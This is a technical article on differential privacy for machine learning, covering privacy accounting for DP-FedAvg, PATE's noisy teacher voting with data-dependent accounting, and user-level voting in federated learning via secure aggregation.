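A similar argument covers the opposite order of the two datasets, so sampling reduces ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ to qδ. When ε is small, the new ε is close to qε, so including one user in a thousand reduces ε about a thousandfold. This factor shrinks as ε grows, because e^ε grows faster than ε. At q = 1/1,000, an ε of 3.55 falls to about 0.033, roughly a hundredfold reduction.

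Over many rounds, part of the benefit comes from each user taking part less often, in about 33 of the 5,000 rounds. If an observer knew which 33, only those rounds would count, and the zCDP formula would give ε of about 53. The rest of the drop, from 53 to 4.63, depends on the observer not knowing which rounds included the user. Whether real training systems can keep the selection both random and secret is disputed, as a later section discusses.

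The moments accountant handles sampling by comparing a normal distribution centred on 0 with a mixture that gives weight 1 − q to that same distribution and weight q to one centred on 1. With q = 5,000/763,430, z = 1 and t = 8, K is about 0.0033 for a sampled round, compared with 36 for an unsampled one. Over 5,000 rounds the sampled values add up to 16.3. Adding ln(10⁹) = 20.7 and dividing by 8 gives 4.63, which matches the published figure.

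At t = 9 the value for one round is three times higher than at t = 8, and ε would be about 8. Because of this jump, a single ρ describes sampled Gaussian noise poorly, and accountants for DP-FedAvg compute the divergence at many orders.

### What the accountant implies for cohort size

McMahan and colleagues tabulated ε for several populations, cohorts and noise levels. They set δ to 1/K^1.1, where K here is the number of users, so δ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a million users. Part of their table reads:

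| Users | Expected cohort | z | ε after 1 round | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 2.44 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 32.38 | 187.01 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

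With a million users and cohorts of 1,000, the computed ε is 1.17 after the first round and rises by only 0.22 over the next 9,999. Almost all of the 1.17 comes from the conversion to ε, which divides ln(1/δ) by an exponent t. For δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, ln(1/δ) is 15.2 and the best t is 13, so this term alone is 1.17. Applying the amplification formula directly to one round gives about 0.03. In the row with z = 3, the 0.47 is likewise 15.2 divided by 32, the largest exponent the accountant evaluated.

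The right-hand side of the table is more informative, because there ε depends mostly on the number of rounds. Cohorts of 1,000 reach an ε of 8.13 after a million rounds, while cohorts of 10,000 pass that level at around 10,000 rounds and end at 187. (Part of the 187 is again due to the accountant, since the figure corresponds to t = 1 and a fractional exponent of about 0.4 would have given roughly 158.) Ponomareva and colleagues give the rule of thumb that ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds while that number is well below (z/q)², and in proportion to the number of rounds beyond that point. At z = 1, (z/q)² is a million rounds for cohorts of 1,000, but only 10,000 for cohorts of 10,000.

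A developer should therefore determine how many rounds the model needs before choosing the cohort size. With a million users and 1,000 rounds, increasing the cohort from 1,000 to 10,000 users raises ε from 1.28 to 3.06 and cuts the noise on the average tenfold. Many developers would accept that trade-off. Over 100,000 rounds, the same increase raises ε from 2.44 to 32, which probably no developer would accept.

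Beyond a certain cohort size, adding more users barely reduces the noise. In the Reddit experiment, keeping ε at 4.63 over 5,000 rounds means raising z as the cohort grows. With 5,000 users per round, the noise on each coordinate of the average is 0.003. With about 23,000, z has to be a little over 3 and the noise is about 0.0021. With all 763,430, z has to be about 103 and the noise is still 0.0020. Including every user in every round would therefore take about 150 times as much computation as including 5,000, and would remove a third of the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that diminishing returns set in at a cohort of n√(ε/T), where n is the total number of users and T is the number of rounds. For this experiment, that is also about 23,000.

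A larger population helps mainly by making q smaller. With a billion users and cohorts of 1,000, ε barely changes between the first round and the millionth. McMahan and colleagues estimate ε = 1.15 for a hypothetical 100 million users with 5,000 per round. That figure also consists almost entirely of the conversion term, so the true value is probably lower.

### Numerical accountants

Some of the excess disappears with a better conversion. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of three conversion rules, including the original one and this sharper one:

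ε = r + ln((λ − 1)/λ) + (ln(1/δ) − ln λ)/(λ − 1).

It lowers the Reddit figure from 4.63 to about 4.2 when applied to the same moments, without changing the training. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) adds that, even for plain Gaussian noise, the tightest result also requires orders between 0 and 1, which the standard definition leaves out.

A more thorough solution is to skip the moments and compute the distribution of the total loss itself, known as the *privacy loss distribution* (PLD). The distribution of a sum of independent variables is the convolution of their distributions, and computers can calculate convolutions quickly with the fast Fourier transform. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) introduced an accountant of this kind. It places the losses of one round on a fine grid, transforms the grid, raises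 every entry to the power of the number of rounds and transforms back. It then reads off δ for any ε from the exact relation

δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))].

In *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, Koskela and Honkela (2021) extended the method to runs whose steps differ and analysed its errors in full.

The grid introduces rounding errors that could build up over thousands of rounds. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, shifted the rounded losses to keep their mean exactly right. The errors then largely cancel, so a much coarser grid is enough. For k identical rounds, the running time grows roughly with √k instead of k^1.5. Their program returns an upper and a lower bound on the true ε, and in their test on DP-SGD the two nearly coincided. The Rényi accountant gave values well above both bounds.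 A third type of accountant, which treats the total loss as exactly normal, gave values well below them and so overstated the privacy. Their implementation accepts only values of δ above 10⁻¹⁰ because floating-point arithmetic has limited precision.

The improvement shrinks as training gets longer. Ponomareva and colleagues compare the Rényi and PLD accountants for a million examples, batches of 5,000, z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. After one pass over the data, or 200 steps, the Rényi accountant gives an ε of 1.2 and the PLD accountant gives 0.59, about half as much. After 100 passes they give 4.95 and 4.62, a difference of only 7 percent. Even small savings matter to developers. Gopi and colleagues point out that reducing ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many passes.

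*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) also describes a newer saddle-point accountant, which reweights the loss distribution towards large losses before applying a normal approximation. All of these methods make the pessimistic assumption that the attacker sees the model after every round, although most developers release only the last one. So far, the proofs that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy rely on assumptions, such as convexity, that neural networks don't meet.

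Even an exact calculation can give the wrong privacy loss if it assumes a different way of selecting users from the one used in training. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, compared independent selection, as in DP-FedAvg, with drawing a cohort of fixed size. In a fixed-size cohort, a new user replaces somebody else, which doubles the sensitivity, so the same guarantee can need twice the noise. For some realistic settings of DP-SGD, they found an ε of about 1 with independent selection and more than 10 with fixed-size batches.

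They also found that some privacy accountants are built on the false assumption that the worst pair of datasets for one step is also the worst for many steps. Their counterexample uses Laplace noise. For sampled Gaussian noise, they proved that one fixed pair is the worst case for adding a user and its reverse is the worst case for removing one. An accountant for DP-FedAvg can therefore compute ε for both and report the larger value.

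### The cost of tuning

The accountant covers one training run, but developers usually try several clipping limits, learning rates and noise levels and keep the best model. If they do this on the private data, their choice of model also depends on that data. McMahan and colleagues' ε doesn't include their tuning of the clipping limit S. This exposed nobody, because they worked with public Reddit posts, but a company that followed the same steps with private messages would understate its privacy loss. McMahan and colleagues did avoid another uncounted privacy loss by taking their 10,000-word dictionary from a separate collection of text. Finding the most frequent words in users' own messages would have required a separate differentially private method.

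The simplest valid approach is to add the privacy losses of all the runs, though Abadi and colleagues noted that a developer who publishes only the best model can get a smaller total. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) cites a 2019 result by Liu and Talwar that when every candidate run is ε-private with δ = 0, choosing the best of them privately can bring the total privacy loss to 3ε. The usual method is to draw the number of runs at random and release only the best model. If the same factor applied to the Reddit model, ε would rise from 4.63 to about 13.9, and the permitted probability ratio from about 100 to about a million. Accounting with Rényi DP often gives a smaller increase when the number of candidates is reasonable.

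These bounds are unlikely to improve much in general. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) connects tuning to the older problem of privately picking the best of m options, where an error of order ln(m)/ε in the winner's score is unavoidable. The bounds it proves for tuning match this limit up to constant factors. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case in which the true privacy loss nearly equals the general bound. It also observes that many researchers still tune exhaustively and report the privacy loss of only a single run. Published accuracy at a given ε is therefore often somewhat higher than it would be if the privacy loss from tuning were counted. Developers can avoid this problem by tuning on public data, if they have some that is similar enough to the private data.

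### Reporting a guarantee

Software now does most of this accounting. Google's differential privacy library includes Rényi and PLD accountants and a routine that searches for the noise level needed to reach a target ε. Gopi and colleagues have also published their software. The harder problem is that ε alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers to state the protected unit, the rule for adjacent datasets, the type of accountant, whether its sampling assumption held in training, and whether the guarantee covers tuning. *We Need a Standard* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to identify nine categories of information for a possible privacy label, including the unit of privacy, the algorithm's settings and the results of practical attacks.

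*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing ε as the headline number. Values of ε at different δ are not comparable. The paper shows, for example, that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A single (ε, δ) pair can also make a model look much less safe than it is. In one example, an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was used to train an image classifier with ε = 8, and accepts false alarms for 10 percent of the records that were not used. Based on ε and δ alone, the attacker could detect up to 99.95 percent of the records that were used, but the full loss distribution lowers that maximum to 61 percent.

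They propose reporting a single number, μ, instead. Detecting one protected unit is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. A smaller μ means more privacy, whatever the size of the dataset. The classifier has μ = 1.57. A numerical accountant can compute μ in seconds.

Gomez and colleagues find that for DP-SGD, μ captures nearly everything in the full distribution if z is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. McMahan and colleagues' main run used z = 1, which is below that threshold, so a developer would have to check the fit. The proposal suits noisy averaging better than noisy voting, where the privacy loss can depend on how strongly the voters agree. Gomez and colleagues list a general formula for the noisy selection step in PATE as an open problem, and they advise PATE users to report the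 tightest guarantee they can prove.

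## The case for voting: teachers, a noisy count and a student

DP-FedAvg adds noise to every parameter of the model in every round. PATE, which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues proposed in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), trains models called teachers without noise and adds noise only to their votes on labels. Outsiders see only the student, a model that learns from the winning labels.

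PATE is attractive partly because it is easy to explain. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 models, trained independently on separate data, that all label a picture as a cat. Their answer probably doesn't depend on any single training picture, and readers can see why without a background in differential privacy. The paper compares adding noise inside the training algorithm to open-heart surgery. PATE doesn't change the training algorithm, so the teachers can be neural networks, random forests or anything else that outputs a label.

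### From teachers to a student

The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer splits the private data into n parts that don't overlap and trains one teacher on each.
2. The developer collects unlabelled public examples and picks some of them for labelling.
3. Each teacher predicts one label for each chosen example x. The number of teachers that predict label j is n_j(x).
4. The developer adds independent Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to every count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count, argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }.
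5. The student trains on the public examples, both the labelled ones and the rest. The developer publishes the student and can delete the teachers.

The noise matters most when a vote is close. If 250 teachers split evenly between two labels, a single teacher can decide the result, and one person's data could decide how that teacher votes. With noise added to the counts, an observer can't tell whether the outcome came from that teacher or from chance.

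The student is necessary because the teachers have no privacy protection. They may have memorised their training data, so the developer can't publish them. The developer also can't let the public query them through the noisy vote indefinitely, because each answer adds to the total privacy loss. The student learns only from public inputs and noisy labels, and the privacy loss depends on how many labels the developer requests from the teachers. After training, the student can make any number of predictions, and an attacker can inspect all its parameters, without further privacy loss for anyone in the private data.

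### The price of a label

If one teacher's data changes, its vote may move from one label to another, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Papernot and colleagues prove that each released label is therefore differentially private with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. The noise has scale 1/γ, so a larger γ means less noise and weaker privacy, though they mistakenly write that it gives stronger privacy. They also give ε = 0.05 per label for their main setting, γ = 0.05, but their theorem gives ε = 0.1.

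At γ = 0.05 the noise has a scale of 20 votes. Under the composition theorem they use, T labels cost

ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ)),

which is 5.8 for 100 labels at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 26 for 1,000 labels at δ = 10⁻⁶. A student that needs tens of thousands of labels, as image classifiers often do, would have no meaningful protection at these prices.

Papernot et al. therefore looked for ways to train a student with very few labels. The best was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The second network also learns to classify, so it can learn what digits look like from unlabelled images and needs labels mainly to name the groups of similar images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the student had 9,000 public images. With labels for 100 of them, it reached 98.0 percent accuracy at an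 ε of 2.04. With 1,000 labels, accuracy rose only to 98.1 percent, while ε rose to 8.03.

They also tried releasing the teachers' full probabilities instead of only the winning label, but the student's accuracy improved too little to justify the privacy loss. Accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher when the teachers labeled the examples on which the student was least certain rather than arbitrary ones, though semi-supervised training still did better.

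With more teachers, the winning label usually leads by more votes, so the developer can add more noise without changing the result. But each teacher then has less data and makes more mistakes. With 250 teachers, the average teacher was right on 84 percent of MNIST digits, while the noisy vote was right on 93 percent. The student trained on the vote's labels was right on 98 percent.

### Gaussian noise and the margin of the vote

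*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song et al., 2018) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and releases the label argmax_j { n_j(x) + N(0, σ²) }. When a teacher switches its vote, two counts change by 1 each, so the vector of counts moves a Euclidean distance of √2. Releasing each label therefore satisfies ρ-zCDP with ρ = 1/σ².

Very large values are much rarer under Gaussian noise than under Laplace noise, so a clear winner is more likely to stay the winner. If n* is the highest true count, the chance that the noisy vote picks any other label is at most

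½ · Σ erfc( (n* − n_j) / (2σ) ),

where the sum runs over the other labels. Here erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tail of a normal distribution, and each term is the chance that the noise overturns the lead over one rival.

With a lead of 4σ over a single rival, Gaussian noise overturns the result 0.23 percent of the time. (The paper's illustration gives about 10⁻⁷, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Laplace noise with the same standard deviation overturns it 0.67 percent of the time. The difference grows with the lead. At 8σ, Laplace noise overturns the result about once in 25,000 votes and Gaussian noise about once in 130 million. The difference also matters more when there are many labels, because each rival adds its own chance of overturning the result.

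With few labels, the choice of noise may hardly matter. Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, reused the original votes of the 250 teachers on two tasks with ten labels each: MNIST and SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. When they assumed the worst-case privacy loss for every label, Laplace and Gaussian noise gave nearly the same accuracy for the same privacy. The advantage in 2018 probably came from the larger number of labels in one task and from a privacy analysis that counts a smaller loss when the vote is clear.

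### Charging less for clear votes

Suppose 250 teachers choose among three labels and σ = 40. The table gives the bound for three possible votes, along with the privacy loss from releasing the winner. The loss is measured as the Rényi divergence at order 14, the order Papernot and colleagues used for MNIST.

| Votes | Chance that the top label loses, at most | Cost of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 240 / 6 / 4 | 0.003% | 0.00002 |
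| 200 / 30 / 20 | 0.2% | 0.0009 |
| 100 / 90 / 60 | 67% | 0.00875 |

The bound of 67 percent is loose because it double-counts the cases in which both rivals overtake the leader. The true chance is about 50 percent.

The privacy losses differ so much because one teacher has far less effect on the outcome when the leading label is far ahead. If one teacher switches from the leading label to the second, the vote of 200/30/20 becomes 199/31/20, and the leader's chance of winning falls from about 99.79 to 99.77 percent. An observer who sees the leader win learns almost nothing about that teacher. The other outcomes become about 10 percent more likely, so they give some evidence, but together they occur only about once in 500 votes. In the vote of 100/90/60, the same switch lowers the leader's chance from about 50 percent by a little over one percentage point, and every possible outcome gives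 some evidence about the teacher.

*Data-dependent accounting* uses this to record a smaller privacy loss. For each label, the developer bounds the chance of an upset using the actual votes. A theorem converts this into a bound on the Rényi divergence, which approaches zero as the chance of an upset does. If the resulting bound is higher than the worst-case bound of 14/σ² = 0.00875, as it is for 100/90/60, the developer uses the worst-case bound instead. The developer then adds up the bounds for all the labels as usual.

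Papernot and colleagues had already used a version of this for Laplace noise. Without changing the noise or the labels, it reduced ε from 5.80 to 2.04 for the 100 MNIST labels, and from about 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 labels on SVHN.

### Refusing to answer

Answering a query causes more privacy loss when the teachers' vote is close, which is also when the teachers are most likely to be wrong. The *Confident aggregator*, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2018, is therefore designed to avoid answering such queries, using two steps.

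1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count, and compare the result with a threshold T.
2. If the result is at least T, release the winner of a fresh noisy vote with a smaller standard deviation σ₂. Otherwise release nothing, and the student does without this label.

The first step needs noise because even a refusal reveals something about the votes. Every check adds to the privacy loss, including checks on examples that get no label, so σ₁ has to be large. The MNIST experiment used T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. Because one teacher can change the highest count by at most 1, the worst-case privacy loss from a check at these settings is about 1/28 of that from a label.

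This much noise makes the filter coarse. At these settings, a unanimous vote of 250 teachers passes only 63 percent of the time, and a vote whose top label has 100 votes still passes a quarter of the time. The student submitted 640 images and received labels for about 283 of them. Larger ensembles can filter better because the noise is smaller relative to the counts. With 5,000 teachers, T = 3,500 and σ₁ = 1,500, a unanimous vote passes 84 percent of the time, and a vote whose top label has 2,000 votes passes 16 percent of the time.

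The Confident aggregator may still use privacy budget on labels that the student could have predicted. The *Interactive aggregator* therefore subtracts the votes implied by the student's prediction from the teachers' count for each label, adds noise to the largest difference, and compares the result with the threshold. Suppose 200 of 250 teachers vote for "7". If the student gives "7" a probability of 0.9, that implies 225 votes, so the difference for "7" is negative and the check will usually fail. With a probability of 0.1, the implied count is only 25, and the difference of 175 makes an answer much more likely.

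If the check fails and the student is confident, the student trains on its own prediction as a label. This causes no further privacy loss because the student model is already private. The check against the teachers comes first so that the student doesn't reinforce a confident mistake. A new student's predictions aren't useful yet, so developers can start with the Confident aggregator and switch later.

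### Results on images and census records

The 2018 experiments covered four tasks. MNIST and SVHN involve recognising digits. Adult uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Glyph involves recognising 150 different symbols, using 65 million images of characters from over 500,000 computer fonts. Its data is much messier than the rest because some symbols are about five times as common as others and at least 10 percent of the images have the wrong label.

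The table below shows the results with the Confident aggregator. The last column gives the ε that the same released labels would have had if each had added the worst-case ρ = 1/σ₂², excluding the threshold checks.

| Task | Teachers | Labels released | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy | ε at the worst-case price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 3.0 |
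| SVHN | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 12.3 |
| Adult | 250 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% | 4.2 |
| Glyph | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 10.0 |

The value of δ was 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and Adult, 10⁻⁶ for SVHN and 10⁻⁸ for Glyph. The Confident aggregator improved on the Laplace version on all four tasks. The Laplace version had reached 90.7 percent on SVHN at ε = 8.19, 83.0 percent on Adult at ε = 2.66 and 72.4 percent on Glyph at ε = 4.3. For Glyph, the paper's prose gives 73.5 percent at ε = 1.02, which differs from the result in its table. Training in two rounds, first with the Confident aggregator and then with the Interactive one, reached 73.2 percent at ε = 0.837.

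The private student for Glyph was almost seven percentage points less accurate than the non-private model. More labels would not have helped much, since a model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77 percent accuracy. Papernot and colleagues suspect the messy data is responsible. The student needs more queries to see enough of the rare symbols, and the teachers tend to disagree about mislabelled images, so labelling those images uses more of the privacy budget.

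These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tasks are small by current standards, and the experiments favoured PATE in two ways. The "public" images came from the same collections as the private ones, so the student trained on the same kind of data as the teachers. The thresholds and noise levels came from a search over many settings, and the reported ε doesn't include the privacy loss from that search.

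The public data also complicates comparisons with other private methods. DP-SGD, the standard record-level method, had reached 97 percent on MNIST at ε = 8. That looks clearly worse than PATE, but DP-SGD used no public images and started from a weaker non-private model. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of how well results in this field hold up, cites a later comparison that also favours PATE at the same privacy budget, though PATE still needs public examples and DP-SGD does not.

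Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the wrong labels matter. In *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022), Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that stronger privacy means more wrong labels and a worse student, even with the Confident aggregator. Their version of PATE gives the student two classifying networks that pick out likely correct labels for each other, and it moves examples with suspicious labels back to the unlabelled set. They report better results than the original on SVHN and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. However, Papernot and colleagues had found in some experiments that students trained on privately chosen labels almost always did better than students trained on the same number of non-private labels. They attribute this to the aggregator, which filters out many of the examples that the teachers would have got wrong.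 Both findings can be true, since filtering removes some errors and the noise adds others.

### An ε that is itself private

The developer can't safely publish the fourth column of the results table, because data-dependent accounting calculates ε from the teachers' votes, and the votes depend on the private data. An attacker who knew everyone's data except one person's could calculate ε with and without that person and see which result matched the published value. The 2016 paper acknowledged this but reported the exact values anyway. This harmed nobody because the research data was public, but a hospital could not safely publish exact values calculated from its patients' data.

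Noise can be added to ε before publishing it, but the worst-case sensitivity is very high. One person's data can change one teacher, and that teacher can change its vote on every example, so the privacy loss from every label may change at once. In practice the votes are mostly clear and a single teacher barely affects the total. Papernot and colleagues therefore use *smooth sensitivity*. For a given set of votes, they calculate how much one teacher could change the total privacy loss. They repeat the calculation for votes that differ by two teachers, three teachers and so on, giving less weight to more distant cases. The largest weighted value sets the amount of noise. This value can be far below the worst case, and because it changes only slightly between neighbouring datasets, the amount of noise reveals little.

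For MNIST, the calculation starts from a Rényi privacy loss of 1.18 at order 14. Publishing this loss privately adds 0.52, and converting to ε and δ adds 0.82. The sanitised ε is therefore 2.52, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.385, compared with 2.00 before sanitising. The same procedure raises ε from 4.96 to 5.45 for SVHN and from 0.837 to 1.00 for the two-round Glyph student. They describe these figures as somewhat optimistic because they chose some of the constants with full knowledge of the data.

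Sanitising the privacy cost makes it safe to publish, but Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023) point out in *Generalized PTR* that the sanitised cost is still not an ordinary differential privacy guarantee. The noise can push the published value below the true cost. More fundamentally, differential privacy has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets, and a cost calculated from one set of votes covers only the dataset that produced them. Formally, the labels have only the worst-case guarantee, which for SVHN is an ε above 12.

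Redberg and colleagues solve this by fixing a privacy budget in advance. The developer privately computes an upper bound on the data-dependent privacy loss that holds with high probability. If the bound is within the budget, the developer releases the student; otherwise, the developer releases nothing. The released student has a true privacy guarantee, equal to the budget plus the privacy loss from the test. On MNIST, with 400 teachers and 200 labels, the method gave a much smaller ε than worst-case accounting over a wide range of noise levels when the teachers mostly agreed. When the teachers often disagreed, the advantage shrank, and with enough noise on the votes, worst-case accounting gave the smaller ε.

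A developer can also use the worst-case bound on ε, which needs neither sanitising nor a test. For MNIST this bound would be about 3.2, including the 640 threshold checks, as long as the developer fixes the number of checks and labels in advance. Data-dependent accounting reduces ε only modestly on MNIST, but by more than half on SVHN and Glyph.

### From records to users

Both PATE papers define adjacent datasets as differing in one training example, so the published guarantees are record-level. McMahan and colleagues noted in 2017 that developers could adapt PATE to protect users, but thought it unsuitable for language models, where every word in the vocabulary is a possible label.

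The adaptation is simple because the privacy proof makes no assumptions about the teachers. It holds even if changing a single training example makes a teacher vote differently on everything. Papernot and colleagues call this pessimistic, but it means the proof also covers changing all of a teacher's data at once. If the developer gives all of a user's records to the same teacher, that user can affect only one vote on each example being labeled, whether they contributed one record or 5,000. The guarantee then becomes user-level with the same ε and the same noise. DP-FedAvg similarly limits each user's influence by clipping their update, but votes need no clipping because each teacher casts only one per example.

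The developer has to assign each user to a teacher in a way that doesn't depend on who else is in the data. If the first 100 users on an alphabetical list went to the first teacher, the next 100 to the second and so on, removing one name would shift users between many teachers, and the proof would no longer apply. Assigning each user at random, independently of the others, avoids this.

Splitting the data without regard to users can greatly weaken their privacy guarantee. If one person's records are spread over k teachers, that person can change up to k votes on every example. With Gaussian noise, the worst-case zCDP privacy loss for each label grows by a factor of k², so it is 100 times as high for a user whose records reach ten teachers. Some later variants deliberately let a person's data reach more than one teacher, within limits. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*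 (2025) describes a version of PATE that copies the data of people who accept weaker protection into several teachers' training sets, while everyone else's data stays with one teacher.

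## Voting with each user as one voter

In PATE, the developer holds everyone's raw data and divides it among the teachers. Zhu and colleagues made each user a teacher instead. Each user trains a model on their own device and votes on labels for the server's unlabelled examples, and neither the data nor the model leaves the device. Zhu and colleagues proposed this as a replacement for DP-FedAvg and compared the two methods.

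### How users vote

Their main user-level method is AE-DPFL, short for aggregation ensemble for differentially private federated learning. With N users and ten classes, it labels one example in four steps.

1. The server sends the example to every user.
2. Each user's model predicts a class. The user records the prediction as ten numbers, with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for each of the others.
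3. The user adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/N to each number.
4. A secure computation adds up the N noisy lists and reveals only the class with the highest total.

The variances of the users' noise add, so the noise on each total has standard deviation σ, as if a trusted server had added it. With 200 users and σ = 25, each user adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The server collects Q labels this way and trains the shared model on them.

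In the other method, kNN-DPFL, users don't train anything. Each user runs the example through a public image network, which converts pictures into lists of features, and finds the k stored pictures with the most similar features. The user then splits one vote among the labels of those pictures, in proportion to how often each label appears. If 30 of a user's 50 nearest pictures show a cat, the user gives 0.6 of a vote to "cat".

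Ponomareva and colleagues say that one drawback of PATE is that training many teachers takes a lot of computation. AE-DPFL spreads this work over the users' devices and requires little communication. For 500 labels and ten classes, each user sends 5,000 numbers in total, and the server can request all the labels at once. In the Reddit experiment with DP-FedAvg, a user would have sent 1.35 million numbers in each of about 33 rounds.

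### Removing a vote or moving it

Counterintuitively, AE-DPFL gives a stronger guarantee for whole users than for single records. If a user leaves, one vote count falls by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. If a user stays but loses one record, their retrained model may predict a different class. One count then falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the sensitivity is √2. The Rényi privacy loss is proportional to the square of the sensitivity, so at order λ the loss per label is λ/(2σ²) for a user and λ/σ² for a record.

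For 500 labels at σ = 25, the user-level zCDP parameter is ρ = 500/(2 · 25²) = 0.4. With δ = 10⁻³, the standard conversion gives

ε = 0.4 + 2√(0.4 · ln 1000) ≈ 3.7,

and Zhu and colleagues report 3.6. For single records, ρ is 0.8 and ε is about 5.5. The factor of two in Rényi loss is therefore a factor of about 1.5 in ε.

The advantage comes from the add-or-remove rule for users. If adjacent datasets differ by replacing one user's data with another's, the replacement can also move a vote from one class to another, which changes two vote counts, and the two guarantees become equal. *Practical One-Shot Federated Learning for Cross-Silo Setting* (Li, He and Song, 2020) describes a similar voting method and uses the replacement rule, so its analysis includes both changes.

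With kNN-DPFL, a single record has less influence because it is only one of k neighbours. Zhu and colleagues give a record-level privacy loss of λ/(kσ²) per label. Their description implies a lower loss of λ/(k²σ²), because swapping one neighbour changes two entries of the user's vote by 1/k each. The user-level privacy loss is the same as for AE-DPFL, since each user still has one vote in total.

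### Counting votes in secret

Each user adds far too little noise to hide their own vote. In the example with 200 users, if the server could read the individual lists, ρ would be 200 times higher and ε would be about 127 instead of 3.7. The guarantee against a curious server therefore depends on the secure computation.

For this step, Zhu and colleagues use the voting protocol from *Fear Not, Vote Truthfully* (Dery, Tassa and Yanai, 2019). Several independent talliers count the votes, and no tallier sees a ballot. For each entry of the ballot, the voter picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is that entry, and gives each tallier the polynomial's value at a different point. A minority of the talliers can learn nothing about the entry from their values, but a larger group can reconstruct it. Each tallier adds up the values received from all voters for an entry, and the sums are points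 on a polynomial whose value at zero is the total vote for that entry. The talliers then jointly compare two totals without revealing either.

The protocol is secure if most talliers are honest. With three talliers, two would have to collude to recover a ballot; with nine, five would. Dery and colleagues measured 9 to 15 milliseconds per comparison with large totals, on cloud machines with a fast connection. Labelling 500 examples with ten classes takes at most about 5,000 comparisons, or roughly 45 to 75 seconds.

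Developers need to solve two problems before they can use this protocol for private training. First, the basic version shows the talliers how the candidates rank. Hiding everything except the winner requires a modified circuit that Dery and colleagues mention but don't describe. Second, their check for cheating voters requires every entry to be 0 or 1, so it rejects honest AE-DPFL ballots, which contain noise. Zhu and colleagues assumed secure counting in their experiments and don't discuss either problem.

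The ε of 3.7 would hold even if the server saw all the noisy totals. Hiding the totals matters for data-dependent accounting, which assumes that an attacker sees only the winner. Zhu and colleagues prove that the noise changes the winner with probability at most

C · exp(−m²/(8σ²)),

where C is the number of classes and m is the leading class's margin in votes. They use this to show that the privacy loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. For their digit-recognition task, they report that data-dependent accounting lowers ε from 3.6 to 2.7.

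Their printed theorem can't produce that reduction, because one term of its bound would by itself add about 3.4 even if all 200 users agreed on all 500 images. The bound on the probability that the winner changes is very loose. For a margin of 100 votes it exceeds 1, while the formula that Papernot and colleagues used for PATE gives about 2 percent. A sharper calculation could therefore justify a lower ε, but a developer doesn't need it here, because exact accounting for Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 2.7 whatever the votes are. Unlike a data-dependent ε, that figure is safe to publish.

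### The argument from model size

Besides clipping bias, Zhu and colleagues object that DP-FedAvg adds noise to every parameter and needs many rounds. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters d, while clipping limits the length of an update to S. In the Reddit experiment, noise of 0.003 on each of 1.35 million parameters had a total length of about 3.5, against a clipping limit of 15. With 100 times as many parameters, the same noise per parameter would have a total length of about 35.

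Using the theory of subgradient methods, a family that includes ordinary gradient descent, they bound DP-FedAvg's error after T rounds by a constant times

GB · ( 1/√T + √(d · ln(1.25/δ)) / (Nε) ).

G limits how steep the loss function is, B limits the size of the region that training searches, and N is the number of users. The 1/√T term is the slow convergence discussed earlier. More rounds reduce it but not the other term, which comes from the noise. A model with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many users to keep the noise term the same.

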